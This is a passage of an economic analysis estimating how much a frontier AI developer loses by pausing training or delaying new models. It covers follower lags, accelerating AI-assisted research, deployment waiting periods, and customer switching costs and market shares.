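Followers have an easier job than leaders because they know what is possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. The online chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V3 almost ten months behind the closed models at the end of that December. (SemiAnalysis rated V3 about level with GPT-4o, which would make the lag seven months.) Twenty-five days later, DeepSeek released R1, which used reinforcement learning to make V3 reason at length, and Raschka puts R1 only 130 days behind.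 The indexes differ, so the two lags are not strictly comparable. Even so, DeepSeek gained months in a few weeks by applying a kind of training that OpenAI had already shown to work.

Followers can also use distillation, which means training their own model to imitate the answers of a leader's stronger model. This saves much of the cost of finding out how to produce such answers. Dearnaley, the commenter who listed Anthropic's other costly steps, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation much harder for Chinese companies and that these companies have started to fall behind as a result, but he offers no measurements. The published estimates don't settle whether he is right, since Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew by a month between its two analyses while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shrank.

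Researchers who change employers also take with them what they know about methods, including unpublished failures. Publication and staff moves spread knowledge mostly among companies that can already use it, because a small team that learns how a rival trained its best model still needs the computers to repeat the work.

Compute limits how closely a follower can trail. Three days after Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A company that can barely serve its customers has few machines to spare for a larger training run. Better methods loosen this limit over time because they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, as Epoch AI explains. A follower can also have too few users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026)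 argues that closed developers may pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their customers. A developer that pauses training keeps collecting that feedback as long as its products stay on sale.

A leader that pauses also stops producing new models for its followers to copy. They can keep distilling the models it already sells, but once they have learned what they can from those, they have to find the next improvement themselves or take it from someone else. A leader far ahead of everyone would slow its followers this way, and would lose less ground to them than the 14-point rate implies. The effect is probably small at present because OpenAI and Anthropic are almost level, so a Chinese developer that can't copy one can copy the other. Pausing also doesn't slow a peer that is almost level with the leader, since the peer depends on its own research, and that peer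 is the rival most likely to take the lead.

### Catching up after a pause

A developer that pauses for six weeks may not stay six weeks behind. It can't save unused chip time for a later run, but new chips that arrive during the pause can make that run larger. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, which is 17% every six weeks. If its capacity grows as fast, a run that starts in January can be 17% larger than one that started six weeks earlier, in November, and can use six more weeks of improved methods.

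In the best case, the developer starts in January from where it would have been by then anyway. It has still lost what it would have learned from the November run and the income from selling that model earlier. As a rough rule, the lasting lag equals the length of the pause times the share of progress that stopped. If the halted runs supply 60% of a developer's progress (an invented figure) and everything else continues, a six-week pause leaves a lasting lag of about three and a half weeks, or one index point. If the developer also stops its small experiments, the share approaches 100%.

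OpenAI's autumn results are consistent with a quick recovery. Despite the September halt and the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about five points higher than GPT-6 Astra had some ten weeks earlier, compared with the three or so points expected from the average trend. Nobody knows how much higher the score would have been without the interruptions, and OpenAI may have done most of the new model's pretraining before they began.

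The only evidence on longer lags comes from companies that fell behind unintentionally. Google took fourteen months to release a model that beat the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and two years to take the overall lead, in March 2025. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, points out that Google had invented much of the underlying technology and should have had a head start of years. Google then fell behind again, which Siegler blames on some mixture of internal politics, lack of focus and attention to other kinds of AI.

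Anthropic went two years without leading the index, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, ProPakistani reported. It was never very far behind in that time. Its lag reached almost five months in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and was down to about one month by February 2026. A developer can evidently spend a long time in second or third place and still regain the lead, provided it can keep paying for ever larger training runs.

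Meta offers the closest example of how a developer's position changes after a year without a new model. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 was one point below the best score. By April 2025, its new Llama 4 was more than eleven points behind, a lag of ten months. Epoch AI's data contain no other Meta model until Muse Spark a year later, which scored 19 points higher than its predecessor and halved the lag to five months. Four months and two more models later, Meta was six months behind. Meta kept training and hiring between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, which a developer in a full pause would not do, so its recovery is closer to a best case.

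xAI also lost ground. Its Grok 4 came within two weeks of the frontier in July 2025, but thirteen months later Grok 4.6 was more than five months behind. Neither company had stopped training, which suggests that a developer can fall as far behind through ordinary setbacks as through a pause of several months.

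## AI-automated research and why it raises the cost of lost time

The figure of 1.2 index points lost per month of pause assumes that rivals improve at a steady rate. They may instead be speeding up, because developers now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyze the results. A better model does more of this work, so the next model arrives sooner or improves by more, and then speeds up later research. This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement. It ranges from everyday help, such as writing code that filters training data, to a model building its own successor with no human involved, which no model can yet do.

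### What a lost month is worth later

The simplest mathematical model of the feedback assumes that a developer's speed depends only on how capable its own models already are:

**Speed of progress = f(own capability)**

Here f is the same rising function for every developer. Suppose two developers start level and one stops for T months. When it restarts, it has the same capability, and therefore the same speed, that both had at the start, so it reaches every later level of capability exactly T months after its rival. The gap in capability, however, grows as the rival speeds up, because it equals the rival's progress over the latest T months.

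For an example, take one month of progress at the starting speed as the unit, and let the speed double every six months. After t months the speed is 2^(t/6), and adding up the progress to that point gives:

**Progress after t months = (6 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/6) − 1)**

The factor 6 ÷ ln 2 is about 8.66, so the rival makes 8.66 × (2^0.5 − 1), or about 3.6, units of progress during a three-month pause. A year after the restart, the rival is at month 15 of its path and the developer that paused is where the rival was at month 12, so the gap is 8.66 × (2^2.5 − 2^2), or about 14.3 units. If the starting speed is the recent average of 14 index points a year, the gap grows from about 4 points to about 17, more than twice the distance between Anthropic and Meta in August.

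### What would change the lag itself

Real developers depend on chips, money and staff as well as their own models, and they learn from one another. The table shows the effect of the same three-month pause a year after the restart, under different assumptions. In every row but the third, the rival's speed doubles every six months throughout.

| What sets the speed after the restart | Lag in time | Gap in capability (units) |
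|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's own capability | 3.0 months | 14.3 |
| The same, but the developer that paused runs 10% slower for lack of chips or staff | 4.2 months | 18.8 |
| Only the developer's own capability, but speed stops rising at twice the starting rate | 3.0 months | 6.0 |
| The developer's own capability, and copying makes the one that paused 10% faster | 1.8 months | 9.2 |
| Only the date, because everyone's chips arrive on a fixed schedule | 0.7 months | 3.6 |

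The lag grows if the leader attracts revenue, chips or staff that the paused developer would otherwise have had. AI-automated research makes a shortage of chips more harmful, because chips also run the AI researchers. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. Parrack applies this to countries, concluding that the United States, with about nine times China's AI compute, could hold back without losing much speed. By the same reasoning, a company with far more chips than its followers could recover from a pause, while one with fewer chips than its main rival would struggle to.

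Copying has the opposite effect. A developer that moves 25% faster than the rival did at the same level would close a three-month lag in a year. Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could learn a lot from its methods. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), when METR studied Anthropic's research this autumn, the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect copying to limit how much ground American developers would lose to China if they all slowed down, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. A company that pauses alone gets less of this protection.

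Diminishing returns reduce the gap in capability but don't shorten the lag in time. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. If this stops the acceleration at twice the starting speed, a three-month lag never amounts to more than six months of progress at the starting speed.

The supply of chips may matter most. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, only compute limits the pace. If chips arrive on a fixed schedule and alone set the pace, a developer that resumes work after a pause matches its rival's speed immediately. The gap stays at 3.6 units, and a year later the rival needs only about 20 days to cover that distance. Multi-year compute contracts bring a frontier developer closer to this case, as long as it can keep paying for them.

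### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and where its compute goes. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated the degree of automation on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. "Led" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while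 a person supervises. No category reached full autonomy.

A model may grade the work of its own family too generously. The same bias would probably have affected February's figure, so the rise is more convincing than the level. The share of work is also a poor measure of speed. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would move only 1.35 times as fast. That calculation leaves out Claude's help with the rest, which could be large because more than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between Claude and a person.

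METR measured more directly how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4.

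These figures are consistent with either a one-time jump in speed or continuing acceleration. If Anthropic's speed jumped once to 1.9 times the old rate and stays there, a three-month lag will always equal 5.7 months of progress at the old rate. If the speed instead rose smoothly over the year, an average of 1.9 implies that it doubles about every seven months, close to the example above, and an average of 1.4 implies that it doubles about every thirteen months. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which favors the second possibility, but outsiders cannot check the redacted analysis.

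They also disagree about the cause. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below 50%. When AI makes researchers more productive, they need more chips to test their ideas, so Anthropic had good reason to expand its experiments at the same time. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, so ten times the labor with the same chips gives only about 3.5 times the progress. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments is separate. The cause matters to a company considering a pause because it would keep receiving chips during the pause but would stop gaining from better models.

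Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI help METR's result would take. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, so doubling its overall pace requires methods to improve roughly two to three times as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, research labor must grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times. Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment, and calls the estimate very uncertain. If it is about right, most of the extra labor goes into making up for the shortage of chips and the difficulty of finding new ideas, and the feedback is much weaker than a tenfold gain in labor suggests.

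Anthropic's own claims became stronger over the same months. In its August risk report, the company said AI was making research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by late September the company's estimate was at least 1.5 times. Anthropic then told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it sets at double the earlier rate. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as warning that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates research, but this warning is about competition and gives no rate of progress.

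In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help can be useful without making progress accelerate, so the remark is much weaker evidence of acceleration than METR's comparison of benchmark scores.

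How far a developer falls behind during a pause also depends on which rival keeps going. If the rival improves at a steady rate, the paused developer would fall behind at the historical average pace. If the rival is accelerating the way METR thinks Anthropic is, the developer would fall behind about twice as fast, and the gap would become harder to close each month.

### Making new models wait

Anthropic's 14-day wait targets the feedback itself. It starts once the company has trained a model that advances the frontier, and it rules out only research meant to make future models more capable. In the commitment, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Anthropic calls the wait an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the delay could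 grow over time. The commitment leaves Anthropic free to sell the model or use it for safety research during those two weeks, so the wait need not cost any revenue directly.

Amodei proposes that legislation set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. A qualified agency could increase the wait substantially.

A wait costs less than a pause of the same length because research continues with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. Doing without it for 14 days loses 2.8 days of progress at the old speed, and the developer can make that up in 2.3 days once it has the new model. The next model then arrives slightly late and has its own wait, so the losses accumulate. In the mathematical model, a wait of W days changes the equation to:

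**Speed now = f(own capability W days ago)**

The table gives the resulting lag behind an identical rival that does not wait, one year after the rule begins.

| Strength of feedback | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: speed doubles every 24 months | 5 days | 18 days | 25 days |
| Medium: every 6 months | 18 days | 59 days | 77 days |
| Fast: every 3 months | 33 days | 96 days | 120 days |

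The same 14-day rule sets a developer back about seven times as much under fast feedback as under slow feedback. A full pause would cause the same lag in all three cases, but during a wait the developer loses only the newest model's contribution, which is small when models help little. In the medium case, the 18-day lag equals 2.2 months of progress at the starting speed, or about 2.6 index points. All these estimates are probably somewhat high because they are based on the assumptions that AI causes the whole acceleration and that every small improvement has to wait, whereas Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier.

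The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gets similar results from a more detailed simulation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model to estimate delays to superintelligence of 37 days for the 14-day wait and 126 days for the 60-day one. The delay grows with each later milestone because more rounds of waiting have passed. If one company waits alone, these delays are a rough guide to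 how much sooner an equally capable rival would reach each milestone.

Several critics think such short delays would do little for safety. Häggström, who wants development to stop, calls 14 days inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day delays would total twelve weeks, even if all research stopped during each one. A total delay that short should also limit the financial cost to the company.

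The 60-to-90-day wait would be more serious for a company that adopted it alone. With medium feedback, the company would be about two to two and a half months behind an equal rival after a year, enough to lose a narrow lead. If the law required all American developers to wait, their ranking would change little, but they could lose most of a three-month lead over the best Chinese models. This estimate assumes Chinese developers get as much help from their own models as American developers do and learn nothing extra from American releases.

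A delay in pretraining seems to set a company back much less. In Lifland's simulation, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. That is equivalent to the delayed run supplying about 6% of the company's progress during those weeks, far below the hypothetical 60% that gave a lasting lag of three and a half weeks. The simulation assumes that the rest of the company's research continues undisturbed, which is optimistic for a company that has also moved staff to safety work.

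Limiting the chips used for research would set a developer back much more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping research on new capabilities at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by about a year. A cap slows experiments from its first day, while a deployment lag takes effect gradually. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) gives this difference as a reason to combine the two.

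A company therefore loses little by adopting a waiting period while its models contribute little to research. As they contribute more, it loses more by waiting and is more tempted to shorten or drop the wait. Because Anthropic calls its waiting rule an experiment, rivals cannot count on it lasting once models contribute heavily to research.

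## Customer switching costs and lock-in

A developer that falls behind during a pause doesn't lose its customers on the day a rival releases a better model. Leaving costs a customer money, work and risk, and economists call the total a switching cost. Many customers also practice multihoming, which means using several suppliers' models at once. They have already paid most of the cost of adding a rival and can shift work to it quickly. A customer gains by moving when:

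**Monthly benefit × months the rival stays ahead > switching cost**

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would save $50,000 a month by switching to a rival's better model, but the switch would cost $200,000. Switching pays off only if the rival stays ahead for more than four months. Leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index have typically kept first place for about 103 days, or less than four months, so this customer would do better to wait. Customers therefore have little reason to leave during a short pause with an announced end, but more reason to leave if they don't know how long the pause will last.

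### Developers who buy through an API

A software developer can often switch AI suppliers by changing a few lines of code. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface, the developer only has to change the model name. Adapting the prompts takes longer, because programmers have usually adjusted them by trial and error to suit one model. The new model may also format its answers differently and break the software that reads them. The developer therefore has to run the product's usual tasks on the new model and compare the results, which could take an afternoon for a hobby project and weeks for a product with many users.

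*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks daily usage of 249 models on OpenRouter from January 11 to April 11, 2025, and examines the release of three new models. Customers adopted each one within weeks. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, usage of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and of DeepSeek did not obviously change, so Anthropic had mostly moved its own customers to a newer product. Two new Google models gained users without an obvious fall in usage elsewhere.

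A rival's release does not necessarily reduce a paused developer's existing usage. In Fradkin's data, customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost more than twice as much per unit of input text and solved 60.4% of the tasks on a coding benchmark, compared with Gemini's 72.9%. But the data end 17 days after Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is too soon to show whether customers left later. Google also at first limited how much each developer could use the model.

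*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is a longer study by staff at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens, the units of text developers use to measure and price usage. The study grouped users by the month they first tried a model and counted how many came back. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of users who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using the same model five months later.

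Some groups of customers may stay loyal to a model because of timing. A new model is sometimes the first to do a certain job well enough, and customers who build on it then have little reason to move afterward. If this is right, a developer that pauses keeps most of its loyal customers but misses the chance to win the next group, and the loss appears only later. The evidence for this is thin, because the 40% retention figure describes the best groups among many. That figure also counts a customer who upgrades to a newer Claude model as lost, so it understates loyalty to Anthropic.

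Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, avoid that last problem by following accounts across all of a company's models, using OpenRouter records from January 2024 to April 2026. Only 12.8% of accounts new to Anthropic were still active in the twelfth week, the best result among five developers. Many of the new accounts probably belonged to people who were only trying a model out. Spending is much steadier, and it shifts between models more than between developers. In the last months of the data, 80% of the ten highest-earning developers were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 35% of the ten highest-earning models.

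In the same records, seven in ten accounts use models from at least two companies, but only 35.8% of applications used more than one model in April 2026, a slightly smaller share than in January 2025. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in data that also cover Microsoft's Azure cloud. More firms were using several models, but most concentrated their use on one. The researchers interpret this as experimentation. A developer's customers can evidently use its rivals' models with little trouble, but they keep each piece of work on its current model until someone tests a replacement.

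OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI usage, and its customers probably switch models more readily than most AI customers, because they chose a service that makes switching easy.

Some software lets users choose a model from a menu, which brings their switching cost close to zero. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors guess they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both tools offer rivals' models alongside Claude. If the investors are right, much of that revenue depended on which model individual programmers picked from day to day.

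Such customers can also become competitors. Cursor has built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an open-weight model from Moonshot, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing legal product. Spellbook's move suggests that a business built on one supplier's model can leave if it has a strong enough reason, even if that reason isn't a better model.

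### Large organizations under contract

To switch suppliers, a large organization has to do everything a small developer does and also get approval. Its security staff examine how the new supplier stores data, its lawyers negotiate terms, and its technical staff connect the model to internal documents and systems. In a bank or a hospital, the approvals can take longer than the engineering. But once the organization has approved a second supplier, it can send that supplier more work without repeating most of these steps.

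Contracts add only limited protection against customers leaving. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage. It has been offering lower prices to those who sign multi-year deals with a non-cancellable minimum spend.

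These deals cover a small part of the business so far. Sacra reports that customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone was $17.0 billion. Even if all the committed money came due within a year, it would cover about a fifth of a year's revenue at that pace. The true share could be somewhat higher, because accounting rules let companies leave contracts of a year or less out of this figure. Commitments grew by 28% in the third quarter and revenue grew by 47%, so customers' contractual commitments fell relative to their spending.

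Cloud contracts make it harder for customers to leave their cloud provider, but not necessarily the AI developer. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through Amazon and Google, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). Many large companies have promised to spend a certain amount with a cloud provider and can buy Claude as part of that commitment. But the same provider usually sells other developers' models too. On Google's cloud, Claude competes directly with Gemini.

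Anthropic also depends on a few large buyers, though less than it used to. Its five largest customers brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none exceeded 10%. About 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the latest twelve months accounted for 74% of revenue. A paused developer could therefore concentrate on keeping a few thousand accounts, but losing several of the largest would hurt its revenue.

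The filing reports Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%. This is weak evidence of lock-in, because in a market growing this fast the figure shows very little about how many customers leave. It means that customers Anthropic had a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total, counting those who left and now spend nothing. If a fifth of the earlier spending had disappeared and the rest had grown slightly more than elevenfold, retention would still be 900%.

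Payment data give a better idea of how many companies use more than one supplier. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks AI purchases at more than 85,000 American businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid at least one AI supplier. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers and 70% of OpenAI's among these businesses.

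Сизов (2026) points out in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* that Ramp's customers include many technology companies but not the large corporations that use other payment systems. One percent of Ramp's customers, a few hundred companies, supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the group.

Customers can add a supplier quickly. The share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. Anthropic's share also rose that month and OpenAI's stayed level, so most of the new Grok customers probably kept their existing suppliers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports the same habit among larger companies, citing a survey in which only 11% of teams had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already used.

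### Shifts in business spending since 2023

The most detailed market shares come from Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic and so has an interest in figures that flatter it. The table combines the latest estimates, from Menlo's *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), with earlier ones that *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reproduces. The two sets agree for 2025, so they probably belong to the same series. Menlo's estimate of all business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold in the latest year, and the last column assumes that each company's market grew at the same rate.

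| Developer | Share in 2023 | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 | Implied growth in sales, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% | 7.4-fold |
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% | 6.2-fold |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% | 2.3-fold |
| All others | 31% | 12% | 5% | 2.3-fold |

OpenAI lost its early lead among businesses, as its market share fell from half in 2023 to about a quarter two years later. Google tripled its share in the same period and then lost more than half of it. Market shares could hardly have moved this much if customers were firmly locked in.

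As the last column shows, Google's sales probably more than doubled in the year its share fell sharply. When a market grows 5.4-fold in a year, more than 80% of that year's spending is new, so shares can change a lot even if few customers switch suppliers. Existing work mostly stays with its current supplier, while new work goes to whichever model looks best when it starts. A developer that pauses is therefore more at risk of losing new business than existing business.

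Across the whole table, a little under two percentage points of market share changed hands each month in both periods. Anthropic's investor may overstate Anthropic's share, but the direction is plausible. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report third-quarter revenue of $17 billion at Anthropic and $10 billion at OpenAI, more than half of it from businesses.

### Consumers and the chatbots held back in 2022

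Consumers face the fewest formal barriers to leaving. Claude's basic paid plan costs $20 a month and subscribers can cancel at the end of any month, while people with free accounts have nothing to cancel. Switching is still inconvenient, because a chatbot that remembers a user's job, family and earlier questions gives more useful answers than one that starts from nothing, and people get used to opening the same app. Most consumers don't follow benchmarks, so they may never notice a small gap in capability.

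Habit seems to have mattered a lot early in this market. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Google also had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but let the public try it only in limited tests, partly because it worried that false or offensive answers would hurt its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Anthropic and Google opened their chatbots to outsiders in March 2023.

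ChatGPT's head start of less than four months turned into a lead that has lasted almost four years. In August 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users, according to Sacra, and Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Weekly counts miss occasional users, so ChatGPT's monthly audience must have been larger than its weekly one, and was probably still well ahead of Gemini's. But Gemini now has an audience of similar scale, which shows that a follower can recover much of the ground if it has the means. Google could put Gemini into its search engine, its browser and the Android phones that people already used. Anthropic had nothing comparable, and its consumer business remains much smaller.

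The 2022 delays are the best historical case of a developer losing a market through caution, but they are an imperfect guide to a training pause. Google and Anthropic each held back a chatbot before users had a favorite, whereas a developer that pauses today already has users whose habits protect it. Google's first public chatbot was also weaker than ChatGPT, so the delay was only part of its problem. Anthropic was a small company in 2022 and might not have been able to serve 100 million people even if it had released Claude first.

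The commercial damage to Anthropic was also smaller than it first looked. After missing the consumer market, the company concentrated on programmers and businesses, and by 2026 it was earning more than OpenAI. Nobody can tell how much more it would have earned if it had also taken an early lead with consumers, but the outcome suggests that a developer can lose one kind of customer without losing the others.

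### Agents and the cost of moving

Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use other software, now account for most AI usage on OpenRouter. Menlo Ventures puts their share of tokens at 80%. Agents give customers some new reasons to stay with a developer. A company that uses an agent has to decide which files the agent may open, what it may change and when it must ask a person. The company also writes instructions for recurring jobs and builds up a record of past work. Much of this depends on one developer's product, especially if the agent runs on that developer's own servers.

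Long tasks also magnify small differences between models. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a twenty-step task without error 82% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 67%. A customer that moves to a model slightly less suited to its systems could see many more failures, and would need thorough tests to detect this before switching. The same effect also makes a slightly better rival more attractive.

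However, agents are good at the technical work of switching models. They can rewrite the code that connects a program to its model, adapt hundreds of prompts and run the tests overnight. Shared standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol also help. The protocol gives applications a common way to offer their data and tools to AI systems, so a company that has connected its software this way can reuse much of the work with another developer's model. People must still approve the new supplier and answer for its mistakes.

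The evidence so far suggests that agents make it easier for customers to switch providers, at least in coding, where agents are most common. SpaceXAI won its new business customers within months, which Kharazian attributes largely to a coding agent. The share of applications that use several models has fallen slightly, but this is only weak evidence that switching is getting harder. Agents probably make switching easier for software developers and harder for large organizations that let agents act inside their own systems, where most of the work of switching is testing and approval.

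### How much spending could move in a month

Contestable spending is the share of spending that customers could move to a rival within a month without breaking a contract, waiting for a new approval or running long tests. Nobody has measured it directly, so the estimates below combine the available data with some guesses.

| Customer type | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who buy through an API | 20% | 35% | 70% |
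| Large organizations | 10% | 17% | 26% |
| Consumers who pay | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| All of Anthropic's revenue | 13% | 23% | 42% |
| All of OpenAI's revenue | 10% | 18% | 34% |

The central figure for developers is close to the share of OpenRouter applications that already use more than one model. The high figure is the share of accounts that use models from more than one company. The low figure is included because OpenRouter's customers are probably unusually willing to switch.

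The estimate for large organizations starts from the 64% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp who also pay OpenAI. About a fifth of spending may be under contract, which leaves 51%. Some of that work can't move without long tests. If a third can move quickly, 17% of the spending is contestable. The low and high estimates use a fifth and a half instead of a third. The fraction that can move quickly is a guess, and Ramp's customers are smaller on average than the organizations this estimate covers.

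The consumer figures are the least reliable. Almost any subscriber could cancel within a month, so the figures depend on how many people would notice a better product and bother to switch. Gemini's growth suggests that this number isn't negligible, but it doesn't show how many Gemini users gave up a paid ChatGPT subscription.

The totals weight each type of customer by its share of revenue. Subscriptions bring in 21% of Anthropic's revenue. The company does not publish how the rest divides between developers and large organizations, so the calculation splits it equally. For OpenAI, the calculation assumes that half of revenue comes from consumers, a quarter from developers and a quarter from large organizations. On the central estimate, about $1.3 billion of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter was contestable.

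Much less than this is likely to move in any one month. Even while OpenAI was losing half its share of the business market, the net shift between suppliers was under two percentage points a month, though that figure leaves out moves that offset each other. A rival also needs enough chips to serve the customers it wins, and OpenAI ran short of chips in September.

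## How revenue falls after a developer loses the lead

When a rival releases a better model, a paused developer's existing customers may leave, its ageing model may sell for less, and new customers may choose the rival. Departures and lower prices reduce the developer's current revenue. Losing new customers reduces only its future revenue, but this can be the largest loss for a fast-growing company.

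A leading developer has typically kept first place for more than three months, so one that pauses just after a strong release may have that long before these losses begin.

### Customers who leave

A simple formula gives the rate at which existing revenue disappears:

**Share of revenue lost each month = contestable share of spending × chance that it moves**

Suppose 8% of customers' spending is contestable in a given month and half of it moves to the rival. The developer then loses 4% of its revenue that month. If this happens every month, monthly revenue after n months is 0.96^n times its starting level. It is down about 12% after three months, 22% after six and 39% after a year.

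These inputs are illustrative. The 8% is far below the 23% of Anthropic's revenue that we estimated above is contestable, but a 50% chance of moving is high. If 23% is contestable and about a sixth of it moves, the loss is again close to 4% a month.

Menlo Ventures' market share figures provide a rough check on the 4% rate. OpenAI lost an average of 2.5% of its share of business spending each month between 2023 and 2025, and Google lost almost 7% of its share each month in the following year. The 4% rate lies between the two, but it is probably too high for customer departures alone, because both companies also lost share when new customers chose competitors.

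Revenue is unlikely to fall at a constant rate. The customers who can switch most easily will leave first, and the loss slows after that. But contracts expire, and the rival's advantage grows while the developer releases nothing, so customers who stayed at first may leave later.

### What an ageing model can charge

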